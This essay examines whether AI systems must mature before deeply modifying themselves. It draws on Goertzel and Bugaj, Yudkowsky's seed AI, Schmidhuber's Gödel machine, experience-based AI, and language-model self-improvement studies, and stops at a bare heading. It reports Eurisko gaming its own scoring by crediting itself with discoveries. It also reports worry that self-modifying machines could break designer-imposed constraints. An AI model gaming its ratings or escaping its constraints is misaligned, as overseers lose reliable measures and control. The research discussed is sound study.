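Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use. This is true of the connections inside most models, which stay fixed until developers train them again, but it is too strong for whole systems. A model can pick up a new task from instructions and examples, and an agent built on a model can keep notes or save useful code for later. Dupoux and colleagues also mention newer methods that adjust a model while it is in use. They find these exciting but consider them minor variations on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns a whole language through daily life.

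Continued training would not be enough by itself. When a neural network learns something new, it often suddenly loses much of what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first noticed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it remains a problem in large language models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. People forget more gradually, partly because the brain divides memory between several systems. The computer scientist Richard Zemel also treats continual learning as an open question in a lecture reported by Columbia Engineering. His team has been working on a memory that follows instructions about what a model should remember, which could be useful for medical records, for instance.

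The developmentalists are therefore right about the weakness, but learning in stages would not fix it. A machine that learns in stages may suffer even more from forgetting, because learning to talk could damage what it had learned about reaching. The researchers whose robot arm progressed from touch to imitation avoided this problem by not letting it revise its earlier skills. Better memory would help both staged learners and language models.

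### Physical skill

Physical skill is a stronger argument for learning through a body. Written descriptions of riding a bicycle leave out most of what a rider has to do, and infants do not learn to walk by watching adults. A robot also cannot try every combination of movements, because it has too many joints and muscles to control. Dupoux and colleagues put the number at roughly 200 to 300 in robotics and animation.

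Engineers often get around this by operating a robot by remote control and recording its movements for it to learn from. The robot then does not have to work out how human movements correspond to its own. But Dupoux and colleagues point out that remote control limits how quickly engineers can add new skills, and how fast and agile the robot can become. They would like robots to learn directly from videos of people. Recent methods that use such videos have reduced the need for remote control but have not eliminated it.

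The progress they describe does not follow a childlike order, however. Many robots now start with a vision system that has already learned from large numbers of images, and some use a model trained on both images and language to guide their movements. In one line of research, a model first learned to predict the movements of a walking humanoid, which made later learning by trial and error easier and helped the robot cope with difficult ground. These robots still had to learn by acting, but they learned a great deal by observation beforehand. The results support the idea that System A can prepare System B, but they do not show that a robot should begin with blurred vision, locked joints or a period of play.

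### Learning from little data

Children need far less language than language models do. Even Elgaar and Amiri's small research models were trained on roughly 3,000 times as much text as a person needs to reach native ability. But children also learn from sight, sound and touch, so a word count leaves out much of their data.

It is less clear that a childlike order of lessons would close this gap. In the BabyLM Challenge, changes to a model's design have worked better than ordering its training texts.

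Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped. In Dupoux and colleagues' scheme, the inner loop (learning within a lifetime) can be fast because the outer loop (evolution) has already gone through millions of lifetimes. A language model starts from nearly random connections, so its training has to provide some of what evolution gave the child. Comparing all of that training with one childhood therefore makes the model look less efficient than it is.

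How much the difference matters depends on the task. Developers can train a model once and copy it to a million users, so training on 300 billion tokens comes to 300,000 per user, a modest amount where text is plentiful. But copying is of little help to a robot that has to learn its way around one particular kitchen, where every mistake may break a plate.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest measuring efficiency directly, by counting how many attempts a machine needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. Such tests could also show what an early period of acting in the world adds, but only if researchers compared systems trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, some of which had that period and some of which did not.

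### Do language models develop in stages?

Language models are also trained in stages. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces answers or takes actions and learns from the rewards. In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, a long period of System A comes before a period of System B.

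These periods differ in kind, so they count as stages. During pretraining, the model only predicts text that someone else has written, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. During reinforcement learning, it learns from experience produced by its own attempts.

Pretraining also prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which needs at least an occasional success to reward. Suppose a task has only one correct answer, ten tokens long, and the model chooses each token from 50,000. A model choosing at random would need about 10<sup>47</sup> attempts on average to produce the answer, so in practice it would never receive a reward. If pretraining has raised its chance of success to 1 in 100, it needs only about 100 attempts on average and can then start to improve. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning is therefore a form of developmental bootstrapping, although neither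 stage resembles infancy.

This view of training helps explain why trial and error works well in some cases and badly in others. A program can learn a board game largely through its own play because it has few legal moves and a clear result at the end. A mathematical proof allows far more possibilities, so the learner needs a good idea of what a proof looks like before practice helps. This view may also explain why language models have become so good at mathematics and programming. People have written a great deal about both, and a computer can often check the answers. Less has been written about how to do everyday physical tasks, and the results are harder for a computer to check.

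But this interpretation gives little support to plans for a childlike machine. If any two consecutive kinds of training count as development, the claim that general intelligence requires development gives almost no guidance on how to build it. The sequence that worked for language models reverses much of the one that Stefik and Price recommend. Its success shows that learning to predict can prepare a system to act, which is only one part of what happens in childhood. It does not show that the two kinds of learning must happen in sequence, and children do both from birth.

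Dupoux and colleagues want machines to switch between observation and action as children do. At present, engineers decide when a language model switches, so in effect they are its System M. To take over from them, a machine would need reliable signals of its own uncertainty and progress. Those signals are likely to be poor early in training, when the machine knows least, and the engineers will probably make better decisions at that stage.

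## Why might deep self-modification have to wait for maturity?

The main argument for leaving deep self-modification until late is that an immature system is likely to be a poor judge of changes to its own mind. It may keep a change that makes it worse at reasoning, and then reason too badly to notice the mistake.

Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, the AI researchers who proposed the AGI Preschool, put deep self-modification last in their theory of how an artificial mind might develop. They set out the theory in a 2007 paper, using their Novamente AI Engine as the example, and returned to it in *Stages of Cognitive Development*, a chapter of *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (2014). In the chapter, they warn that the first version of such a system will not look intelligent, any more than a newborn baby does, even if its engineers have done everything right.

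### Four stages of inference control

The theory is about systems that reason with uncertain knowledge. Goertzel and Bugaj say such a system has four parts: a way to represent facts, a way to represent how certain they are, rules for drawing conclusions, and inference control, which determines which conclusions to draw and in what order.

Inference control matters because the possibilities multiply. If a system can draw ten conclusions at each step, there are 10<sup>12</sup>, or a trillion, possible chains of 12 steps. If good control narrows each choice to two, only 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, remain. Goertzel and Bugaj think people apply rules of inference rather badly but are very good at choosing which ones to apply. They blamed poor control for the weakness of the automatic theorem provers of the time, which they ranked well below a mediocre mathematics student.

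They define each stage by how the system controls its inference:

| Stage | Inference control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infantile | Simple and built in | Learns that "ball" refers to a certain kind of object |
| Concrete | Learned from experience with similar cases | Follows longer chains of reasoning about familiar situations |
| Formal | Guided by an understanding of what makes a problem easy to reason about | Designs an experiment |
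| Reflexive | Itself something the system studies and changes | Works out a better formula for combining probabilities |

According to Goertzel and Bugaj, chains of inference in the infantile stage are only about a dozen steps long, so standard search methods are enough. For longer chains, the system must have learned from experience how to control its inference.

Goertzel and Bugaj illustrate the formal stage with one of Piaget's problems, finding out what makes a pendulum swing quickly. A child at this stage may try a short string and a long one, each with a light weight and a heavy one. The results show clearly that the length of the string matters and the weight does not. Goertzel and Bugaj point out that the child has chosen experiments whose results are easy to reason about, which takes some grasp of how reasoning works. An AI system might use abstract logic from the start, so they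 do not treat abstraction as the mark of this stage. The new ability is applying inference to inference control, which means forming and testing ideas about how best to reason.

In the reflexive stage, the system acts on what it has learned about its own reasoning. Goertzel and Bugaj's example comes from Probabilistic Logic Networks, the part of their design that handles uncertain inference. One of its formulas estimates what share of As are Cs from what it knows about a third group, B:

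P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not B | A) × P(C | not B)

The formula assumes that the As among the Bs are typical Bs. If the system knows that all penguins are birds and that 90 percent of birds can fly, it will conclude that 90 percent of penguins can fly (1 × 0.9 + 0). The design already includes a second formula that works better in some contexts. Goertzel and Bugaj suggest that an advanced system could notice where both formulas give wrong answers and add its own.

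Full self-modification, in which the system can revise any of its internal structures, comes at the end of the reflexive stage or as a separate stage after it. Goertzel and Bugaj expect it to be indirect at first. People indirectly change how they think when they practise reasoning about probabilities until it becomes automatic. An AI system could eventually make such changes directly by editing its own structures.

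The order of these stages follows partly from their definitions, since a system can't deliberately improve its inference control before it can reason about inference control. The order is also less strict than it looks, because a system in the concrete stage already learns new ways to direct its reasoning, which is a modest form of deep self-modification. The theory leaves deliberate change without limits until last. Goertzel and Bugaj expect development to be continuous and uneven, with some abilities ahead of others.

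Nor is this the only way to acquire good inference control, as the language models that have proved long-standing conjectures show.

### A self-model, good proposals and a judge

The argument for waiting applies to any system meant to improve itself, because such a system needs a model of itself, good candidate changes, and a way to judge those changes.

A self-model lets a system predict what a change to itself will do. Without one, a program might delete old memories to run faster even though its planning depends on them. A self-model isn't strictly necessary, since evolution improved brains without one, but a system that lacks one has to try each change to learn its effects.

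Good self-modifications are hard to find. In a program a million characters long, with a hundred characters to choose from, there are about 100 million ways to change a single character. Nearly all would break the program or do nothing useful. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) complain that researchers usually take a candidate change as given and ask only whether the system can show that it is beneficial and safe. They consider it much more important to ask where candidates come from and how to build a system that can evaluate them.

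Even AI systems that are good at producing changes still have difficulty judging them. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic says its developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for its AI systems, yet they have to check it line by line. One researcher told the magazine that verification was "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI cannot tell whether its work is good, a self-improvement process meant to run indefinitely may stop after its first round.

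A more capable system is likely to be better at all three tasks, so maturity should help. But the system doesn't have to do all three itself. Engineers can give it an accurate description of its own code, and a teacher or an automatic test can judge its proposals. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for a system that must do all three alone.

### How accurate the judge must be

Suppose that one proposed change in ten makes a system better by one unit, and each of the others makes it worse by one unit. The system keeps the changes it judges to be good. If it is equally accurate about good and bad changes, its average gain per proposal is

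gain = g × a − (1 − g) × (1 − a)

where g is the share of proposals that help, here 0.1, and a is the accuracy of the judge. The results for 100 proposals are:

| Accuracy | Good changes kept, out of 10 | Bad changes kept, out of 90 | Average gain per proposal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 8 | 18 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.9 | +0.09 |

When only one in ten proposed changes is good, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time does more harm than good because it lets through too many bad changes. The system would do better to reject every change. It breaks even when the judge is right 90 percent of the time, and gains above that. In general, this competence threshold is a = 1 − g, where a is the judge's accuracy and g is the share of proposals that are good. If half the proposals were good, any accuracy above 50 percent would be enough, but if only one in a hundred were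 good, the judge would need more than 99 percent. An immature system is likely to have both bad proposals and bad judgment, so it may be far below the threshold.

However, a weak judge can compensate by being strict. Suppose the judge's scores for good and bad changes form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time about both kinds could raise its standard until it kept only 1 percent of the bad changes. It would still keep about 26 percent of the good ones, so its average gain per proposed change would be 0.1 × 0.26 − 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.017. It could then improve slowly without first becoming a better judge.

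### Undoing bad changes

The table also assumes that every accepted change is permanent. Suppose instead that the system judges each accepted change again after a tenth of the eventual benefit or harm has occurred, and undoes any that now seem bad. This second judgment is also right only 80 percent of the time.

Of the 8 good changes it accepted, the system keeps 6.4 and wrongly undoes 1.6, for a total benefit of 6.4 + 0.16 = 6.56 units. Of the 18 bad changes, it undoes 14.4 and keeps 3.6, for a total harm of 1.44 + 3.6 = 5.04 units. Over 100 proposals it gains 1.52 units, or about 0.015 per proposal, compared with a loss of 0.10 before. The system can now improve itself with the same poor judgment because it can undo most of the bad changes it accepted.

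This works only if the second judgment does not repeat the errors of the first. A system that misunderstands its own planning may misread a trial's results for the same reason it approved the change. The system must also be able to undo the harm. If one of the 18 bad changes were irreversible and did ten units of harm, the average result would fall to a loss of about 0.08 units per proposal. Restoring an old version of a program is easy, but it does not recover data the program destroyed elsewhere or repair a machine it broke.

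The same arithmetic applies to ordinary learning, yet nobody thinks children should put off learning facts until they can judge them well. The difference is that a bad learning rule affects everything the system learns afterwards, while a false belief about penguins does limited damage. A deep change can also impair the system's ability to judge later changes. If its accuracy in the first example fell from 91 to 89 percent, it would go from gaining slightly to losing slightly, and further bad changes could lower its accuracy even more.

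Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, had trouble of this kind. It discovered new rules of thumb, including rules for finding other rules, and scored each one for usefulness. One new rule soon had almost the highest score possible. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program had created a rule that made its scoring less reliable, and Lenat was able to spot the problem from outside.

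### Seed AI

In the early 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "seed AI", an AI designed from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. He thought a seed AI would gain nothing from self-modification until its parts worked together well enough to produce some general intelligence, and that even then it would be weak at first. He therefore expected a young AI to work on small parts of itself, with its programmers supplying simple measures of success.

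Yudkowsky distinguished four levels of understanding that such a system might have of its own code:

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Rewrite code without changing the method it uses, as programs called optimising compilers already do |
| 2 | Replace one method with another that serves the same purpose |
| 3 | Connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls an idea, to particular methods, and so invent and test new ones |
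| 4 | Understand how its parts together produce intelligence, and add a new process that contributes to it |

The AI cannot be sure of doing better than its programmers at any of these levels. For example, it may be able to invent new methods but invent only bad ones.

He also explained why early self-improvement would probably not take off. When an AI becomes more intelligent, it may be able to go back and improve a part it has already worked on. Suppose each unit of improvement enables it to make k units more. The total that follows from one unit is then

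1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + k<sup>3</sup> + …

which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.2, one unit leads to 1.25 units in all, so the programmers still do most of the work. If k is 0.9, it leads to 10. If k stays at 1 or above, the improvement has no limit. Yudkowsky expected the equivalent of k to be small while the AI was responsible for only a few of its own parts. He also thought that human history was a poor guide to what would happen later, because people have built up knowledge with brains that hardly changed, whereas a seed AI would improve the thing that does the improving.

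Seed AI therefore begins deep self-modification before it is mature, but only once it has a working mind, and the changes it can make become deeper as its understanding grows. This resembles Goertzel and Bugaj's order of stages, but Yudkowsky thought an AI might become good at programming while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive, if it could perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes and colours. AI systems have since become very good at programming, but they did so by training on huge amounts of human code and text.

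### The bootstrap fallacy

Researchers who dismiss unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy" expect every self-improving machine to run out of steam, or in the terms above, they expect k to fall below 1 and stay there. Hall considers three main arguments for their view:

- Animals learn, but only up to a ceiling. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. People also seem to learn in set phases and then settle into a stable understanding of the world.
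- Attempts to build self-improving programs had all stalled. Eurisko and an earlier program of Lenat's, AM, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, and both ran out of steam after a promising start.
- A learner needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, but the stronger its assumptions, the less it can learn that does not fit them.

On the other hand, Hall argues that evolution faced the same problem as AM. More complex organisms can be changed in more ways, so a blind search should have stalled at single cells. Evolution did not stall, so it must have had some way to keep the search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it.

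The argument Hall finds most convincing is about science. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and become set in their ways, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Its members have different assumptions, so it can try many of them. If each of 20 scientists had an independent 20 percent chance of starting from the right assumption, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99 percent. The others would still have to recognise who was right. Hall reasons that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

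Hall therefore sets a very high threshold for unlimited self-improvement. Using IQ as a rough guide, he suggests that the average person may fall just short of it, though he warns that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. He adds that a person who built an AI as intelligent as themselves would not have shown that either of them could improve without limit. Running the same AI a thousand times faster would not necessarily let it understand anything new.

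One of his reasons for expecting slow progress has turned out to be wrong. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. Programming is now one of the things AI does best. His argument about a community of researchers does not depend on that prediction, but it applies only to unlimited improvement, not to the single useful changes that a weaker system might make.

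### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposes a program that would not have to wait for maturity. It may rewrite any part of its own code at any time, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is useful. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on mathematical statements that refer to themselves inspired it.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, or starting assumptions, about its hardware, its own code, its environment, and the rewards and costs of what it does. It works like this:

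1. While the problem solver acts, the proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove things about them.
2. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a valid rule of inference to earlier lines, so it cannot slip in a false step.
3. It checks whether the latest line of the proof states that carrying out the rewrite now would be better than leaving the code alone.
4. If so, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

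"Better" refers to a measure of utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the expected value. The proof must show that u is higher if the machine makes the rewrite now than if it does not.

A machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching, so the value of waiting includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would gain it 10 units, but with another minute of searching it would find one that gains 15. Waiting is then better, so it cannot prove that it should make the first rewrite now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

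If a machine must prove that a change is good before accepting it, and its axioms are true, it never accepts a harmful change, however few good ones it can recognise. If it could prove the value of only one good change in a thousand, its average gain in the earlier example would be 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001 units per proposal, not counting the resources the search uses. That is tiny, but not a loss. So in principle the machine can safely rewrite itself from the start, which contradicts the claim that deep self-modification must come last.

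But its designers have given it much of what other systems would have to acquire. It starts with an exact description of its own code and rules of proof that yield only true conclusions if the axioms are true. In Sloman and Chappell's terms, its judgment is preconfigured, like a foal's ability to walk.

### The cost of proof

The Gödel machine needs extra computing time to reach this certainty. If it went through all possible proofs from shortest to longest, the time needed to find a proof would grow exponentially with its length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that write proofs, since a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. He shows that the time this method needs grows no faster than necessary as problems get larger.

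That guarantee holds only up to constant factors, which may be enormous. In searches of this type, each extra bit in a program's length typically halves its share of the computing time. A 50-bit program would get about one part in 2<sup>50</sup>, so a proof it could write in one second would take about 36 million years. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the method leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the machine could in principle speed up its own search. But it would first have to use the slow search to prove that the faster one was better.

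Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must pass up some useful changes even if it has unlimited time. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, people cannot do much about it either. But engineers constantly make changes they cannot prove to be improvements, and keep the ones that work.

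A further problem comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A machine therefore can't generally prove that a successor with the same axioms will make only good changes. It may be able to prove this about a successor with weaker axioms, but then the axioms would get weaker with each generation.

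The proof also depends on the axioms about the environment. Bas Steunebrink, who worked on self-improving systems in Schmidhuber's research group, told the Future of Life Institute that "we cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity". Designers also cannot foresee every environment the machine will encounter. An axiom about a kitchen robot's surroundings may be true in the laboratory but false once a child runs across the floor. In the example above, if false axioms led the machine to accept even one harmful change in 9,000, it would lose everything it gained. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later self-rewriting system, tests its changes instead of proving their value.

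### Experience-based AI

Steunebrink and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, proposed a different approach in their 2016 paper. An experience-based AI, or EXPAI, makes many small changes to itself without first proving anything about them, and lets experience determine which ones survive. A teacher guides its growth by choosing what it experiences. Steunebrink (2017) lists five properties that each change should have:

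- Fine-grained: it alters only a very small part of the system.
- Additive: it adds something new and leaves the old part in place.
- Tentative: the system treats it as being on trial.
- Rated over time: the system keeps a record of how well it works.
- Revertible: the system can undo it.

Suppose a robot normally has to see a pattern ten times before relying on it. It might add a rule that three times is enough for patterns involving heavy objects. This is a deep change because it affects how the robot learns, but it applies only to heavy objects, and the old rule still exists. If the robot starts to make more mistakes with heavy objects, it can drop the new rule.

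This approach makes candidate changes much easier to find, because proposing a small addition does not take great insight. It also relies less on judging changes in advance, since the system can wait to see how they turn out. But the system does need a good education. Steunebrink recommends many "pressure tests" over the system's life to develop and check its understanding of the constraints it must respect. A teacher might set a task that the system can finish on time only by breaking a rule. Some of the constraints may be ethical, and Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, suggest matching ethical teaching to an AI's stage of development.

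These tests are central to the project's purpose. According to the description of the Future of Life Institute's *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)* grant, highly intelligent machines might use self-modification to break constraints their designers imposed. Researchers usually studied how to prevent this through mathematical proof, but Steunebrink wanted an alternative that did not depend on a perfect description of the world.

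Small changes are safer than large ones, but their effects are harder to measure. If a change raises a robot's success rate from 80 to 90 percent, about 200 trials with the change and 200 without it will usually be enough to detect the improvement. If it raises the rate only from 80 to 81 percent, the robot needs about 25,000 trials of each kind. A robot that rates every small change by experience alone may take a very long time to learn which ones helped.

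Harm can also build up unnoticed. Suppose each of 200 changes makes a system 0.5 percent less likely to respect a constraint, which is too little for a test of that change to detect. After all 200, the likelihood will be about 37 percent of its original value (0.995<sup>200</sup>). The teacher therefore has to test the whole system regularly as well as each new part. If a test fails, the change responsible may be hard to undo because later changes may depend on it.

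Some improvements may also be impossible to reach in small steps. Simon's burglar could open the faulty safe because each dial clicked when it was set correctly. But if a learning method improves only when five of its parts change together, no single change will get a good rating, and the system will discard each one.

### Does gradual growth refute the claim?

Experience-based AI contradicts the simplest version of the maturity claim, that a system should not change how it learns until it can judge its ways of learning well. Even a system with poor judgment can safely make a small change if the change is on trial and the system can undo it. An immature system may also need such changes to mature, since it can hardly learn to judge changes to itself without making any.

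The approach still requires competence, but less for each change, and the teacher supplies some of it. The teacher chooses the lessons, runs the pressure tests and can stop the system if it fails them, much as Turing's experimenter judged each version of the child machine. Without the teacher, the system would have to rely on its own ratings, which could go wrong as Eurisko's did.

The claim is easier to defend if it is about degree. The size of the change a system can safely make by itself depends on how well it can judge the result, how much harm the change could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. On this view, a young system could change a learning rule for heavy objects but not the procedure it uses to rate all its rules. The case for waiting is strongest for that procedure and for the means of restoring an earlier version, because every other safeguard depends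 on them. Even for these, an outside judge could help by keeping an untouched copy of the system and comparing it with the altered one.

This version of the claim could still be wrong, because an immature system might make large changes to its own judgment, without outside help, and improve more reliably than one that started small. Evolution is close to a counterexample, since it redesigned brains without understanding them. But it worked on whole populations, which could survive losing most of the individuals with harmful changes. Engineers can imitate this by altering many copies of a program and discarding the failures, if they have a sound test for failure and the copies do no harm in the meantime.

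## What do today's self-improving systems show about a competence threshold?

Researchers can look for a competence threshold by giving a weaker and a stronger system the same means of improving themselves. Several groups have done this with language models since 2022, and the stronger model often improved while the weaker one stayed the same or got worse. But the experiments changed different things. Some changed the model's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, while others rewrote only the code around the model. In a few cases, AI systems have changed the process that trains the next model.

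Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, separate the learner, which does the task, from the improver, which gathers experience and uses it to update the learner:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = U<sub>φ<sub>t</sub></sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, D<sub>t</sub>)

φ<sub>t+1</sub> = R(φ<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, D<sub>t</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the learner after t rounds, φ<sub>t</sub> is the improver, and D<sub>t</sub> is the latest experience. U updates the learner, and R revises the improver. If a robot practises grasping and drops fewer cups, only x has changed. If it also detects that it has too few examples of objects slipping, and collects more in all its later training, φ has changed too. In ordinary training, φ stays the same.

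### Learning from one's own reasoning

An early method, STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), changes only the weights. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used it to have a language model write its own training examples:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then reasons its way through thousands of problems whose answers the researchers already know.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discards the rest.
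3. It retrains the original model on the reasoning it kept, and the retrained model begins the next round.

The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose from 36.6 to 72.5 percent, close to the 73.0 percent scored by a model about 30 times larger. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose only from 3.1 to 10.7 percent.

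The older and smaller GPT-2 could not begin to improve, even on addition, though Zelikman and colleagues give no figures for it. The reason is that a model needs some correct solutions to learn from. Solving 1 percent of 2,000 problems gives it 20, but if it solves none, more rounds of training don't help.

When GPT-J got a problem wrong, the researchers gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained it on this reasoning as if it had received no hint. After one round, its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from less than 1 percent to 32 percent. Without hints, the model learned addition in stages, and was generally poor at adding numbers of a given length until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once. The stages therefore came from a lack of feedback on the harder problems, and the hints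 largely removed them.

STaR also works badly when a model can easily guess the answer, because it checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 90. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, it will guess about 45 correctly, so 82 percent of the reasoning STaR keeps will be bad. If the same model reasoned soundly on 60 questions, the figure would be 25 percent. If the answers were almost impossible to guess, the figure would be close to zero in both cases. How good a model must be to benefit from STaR therefore depends on how well the test detects bad reasoning.

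### Marking one's own answers

In STaR, the researchers supplied the correct answers. A model that has to improve by itself must mark its own work, which is useful only if its marks help to separate its good answers from its bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps. They had each model answer every question 128 times and mark each answer, then discarded the answers with low marks. They call the benefit the generation-verification gap:

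gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

If half of a model's answers are correct, but 60 percent of those it keeps are, the gap is 10 percentage points. Retraining the model on the answers it kept should then bring its accuracy close to 60 percent. A model that is already 99 percent accurate can gain no more than one point, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap. For each question, they divided the gap by the room left for improvement, then averaged the results. The figures below are for Alibaba's Qwen-2 models on school mathematics problems, when each model wrote out its reasons and gave every answer a mark out of ten:

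| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

With this way of marking, the relative gap tended to grow roughly with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. But in the older Qwen-1.5 family, it fell from 6.9 percent at 4 billion parameters to 5.5 percent at 7 billion. The plain gap showed no clear trend, and neither did the relative gap under some other ways of marking.

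Song and colleagues' figures are less clear-cut than their conclusion that small models cannot improve themselves. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained up to 4.6 points when it only had to label each answer correct or incorrect, and the program kept the answers the model was most confident about.

The sharpest threshold appeared on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved about 2 percent of them at best and gained nothing from checking their own answers. The model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 percent, but 25.8 percent of the answers it kept after checking were correct. A finished sudoku is easy to check, so the smaller models' failure to benefit is surprising. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data for most models included examples of people checking mathematics, but not sudoku.

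No model improved by even one point on trivia questions, because a model that lacks a fact also can't verify answers that depend on it. The largest Qwen-2 model was therefore above the threshold for sudoku but below it for trivia, which makes it hard to assign the model a single level of maturity.

When the researchers retrained models on the answers they kept, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. Models above the threshold could improve for only a few rounds.

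### Habits that prepare a model to improve

Two models of similar size and initial skill can differ greatly in how much they gain from practice. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and were trained with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving the puzzles. Qwen ended at about 60 percent and Llama at 30 percent.

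Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did all four far more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes shows it in a successful attempt, so training had little to strengthen in Llama.

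To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning, with examples written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. It improved just as much when every example showed the right habits but reached a wrong answer. When meaningless filler replaced the reasoning in the examples, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone did not help.

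Another experiment used ordinary mathematical writing instead of Countdown puzzles. The researchers selected documents that contained the habits, had a larger model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on the results. Llama again caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a version trained on documents with few of the habits improved little.

This is some of the best evidence for developmental bootstrapping in language models, because the researchers added an early skill, compared it with suitable controls, and found that later learning improved. However, they tested only two small models on one game, and Llama improved somewhat without help. The habits made practice more productive, but a model without them might still learn the game. The experiment also shows that a model can gain the necessary competence from a teacher instead of developing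 it alone.

### Rewriting the code around a model

Engineers often surround a language model with a program that calls it many times, tests its answers and combines the best ones. In 2023, the Self-Taught Optimizer had a model improve a program of this kind. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a simple "improver", which asks the model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

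I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L)

where I<sub>t</sub> is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to other problems. The weights of L never change.

With OpenAI's GPT-4, the average score rose over several rounds. One of the improved improvers also did better than the original on five kinds of problem that were not used during self-improvement. On 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, its solutions scored 75 percent, compared with 21 percent for the original improver's.

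Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, made their improvers worse on average. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs achieved a gain of at least 3 percent. Yet the original improver had scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (65 percent) than with GPT-4 (61 percent), because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time. The initial score therefore did not predict which model could improve its improver. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its changes, such as randomly replacing parts of the code, did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's longer code.

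The Self-Taught Optimizer comes closer than STaR to testing the claim about deep self-modification, because the system changes how it searches for improvements. Its results support a threshold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this method. Zelikman and colleagues think weaker models might succeed with a better starting program or a larger budget.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

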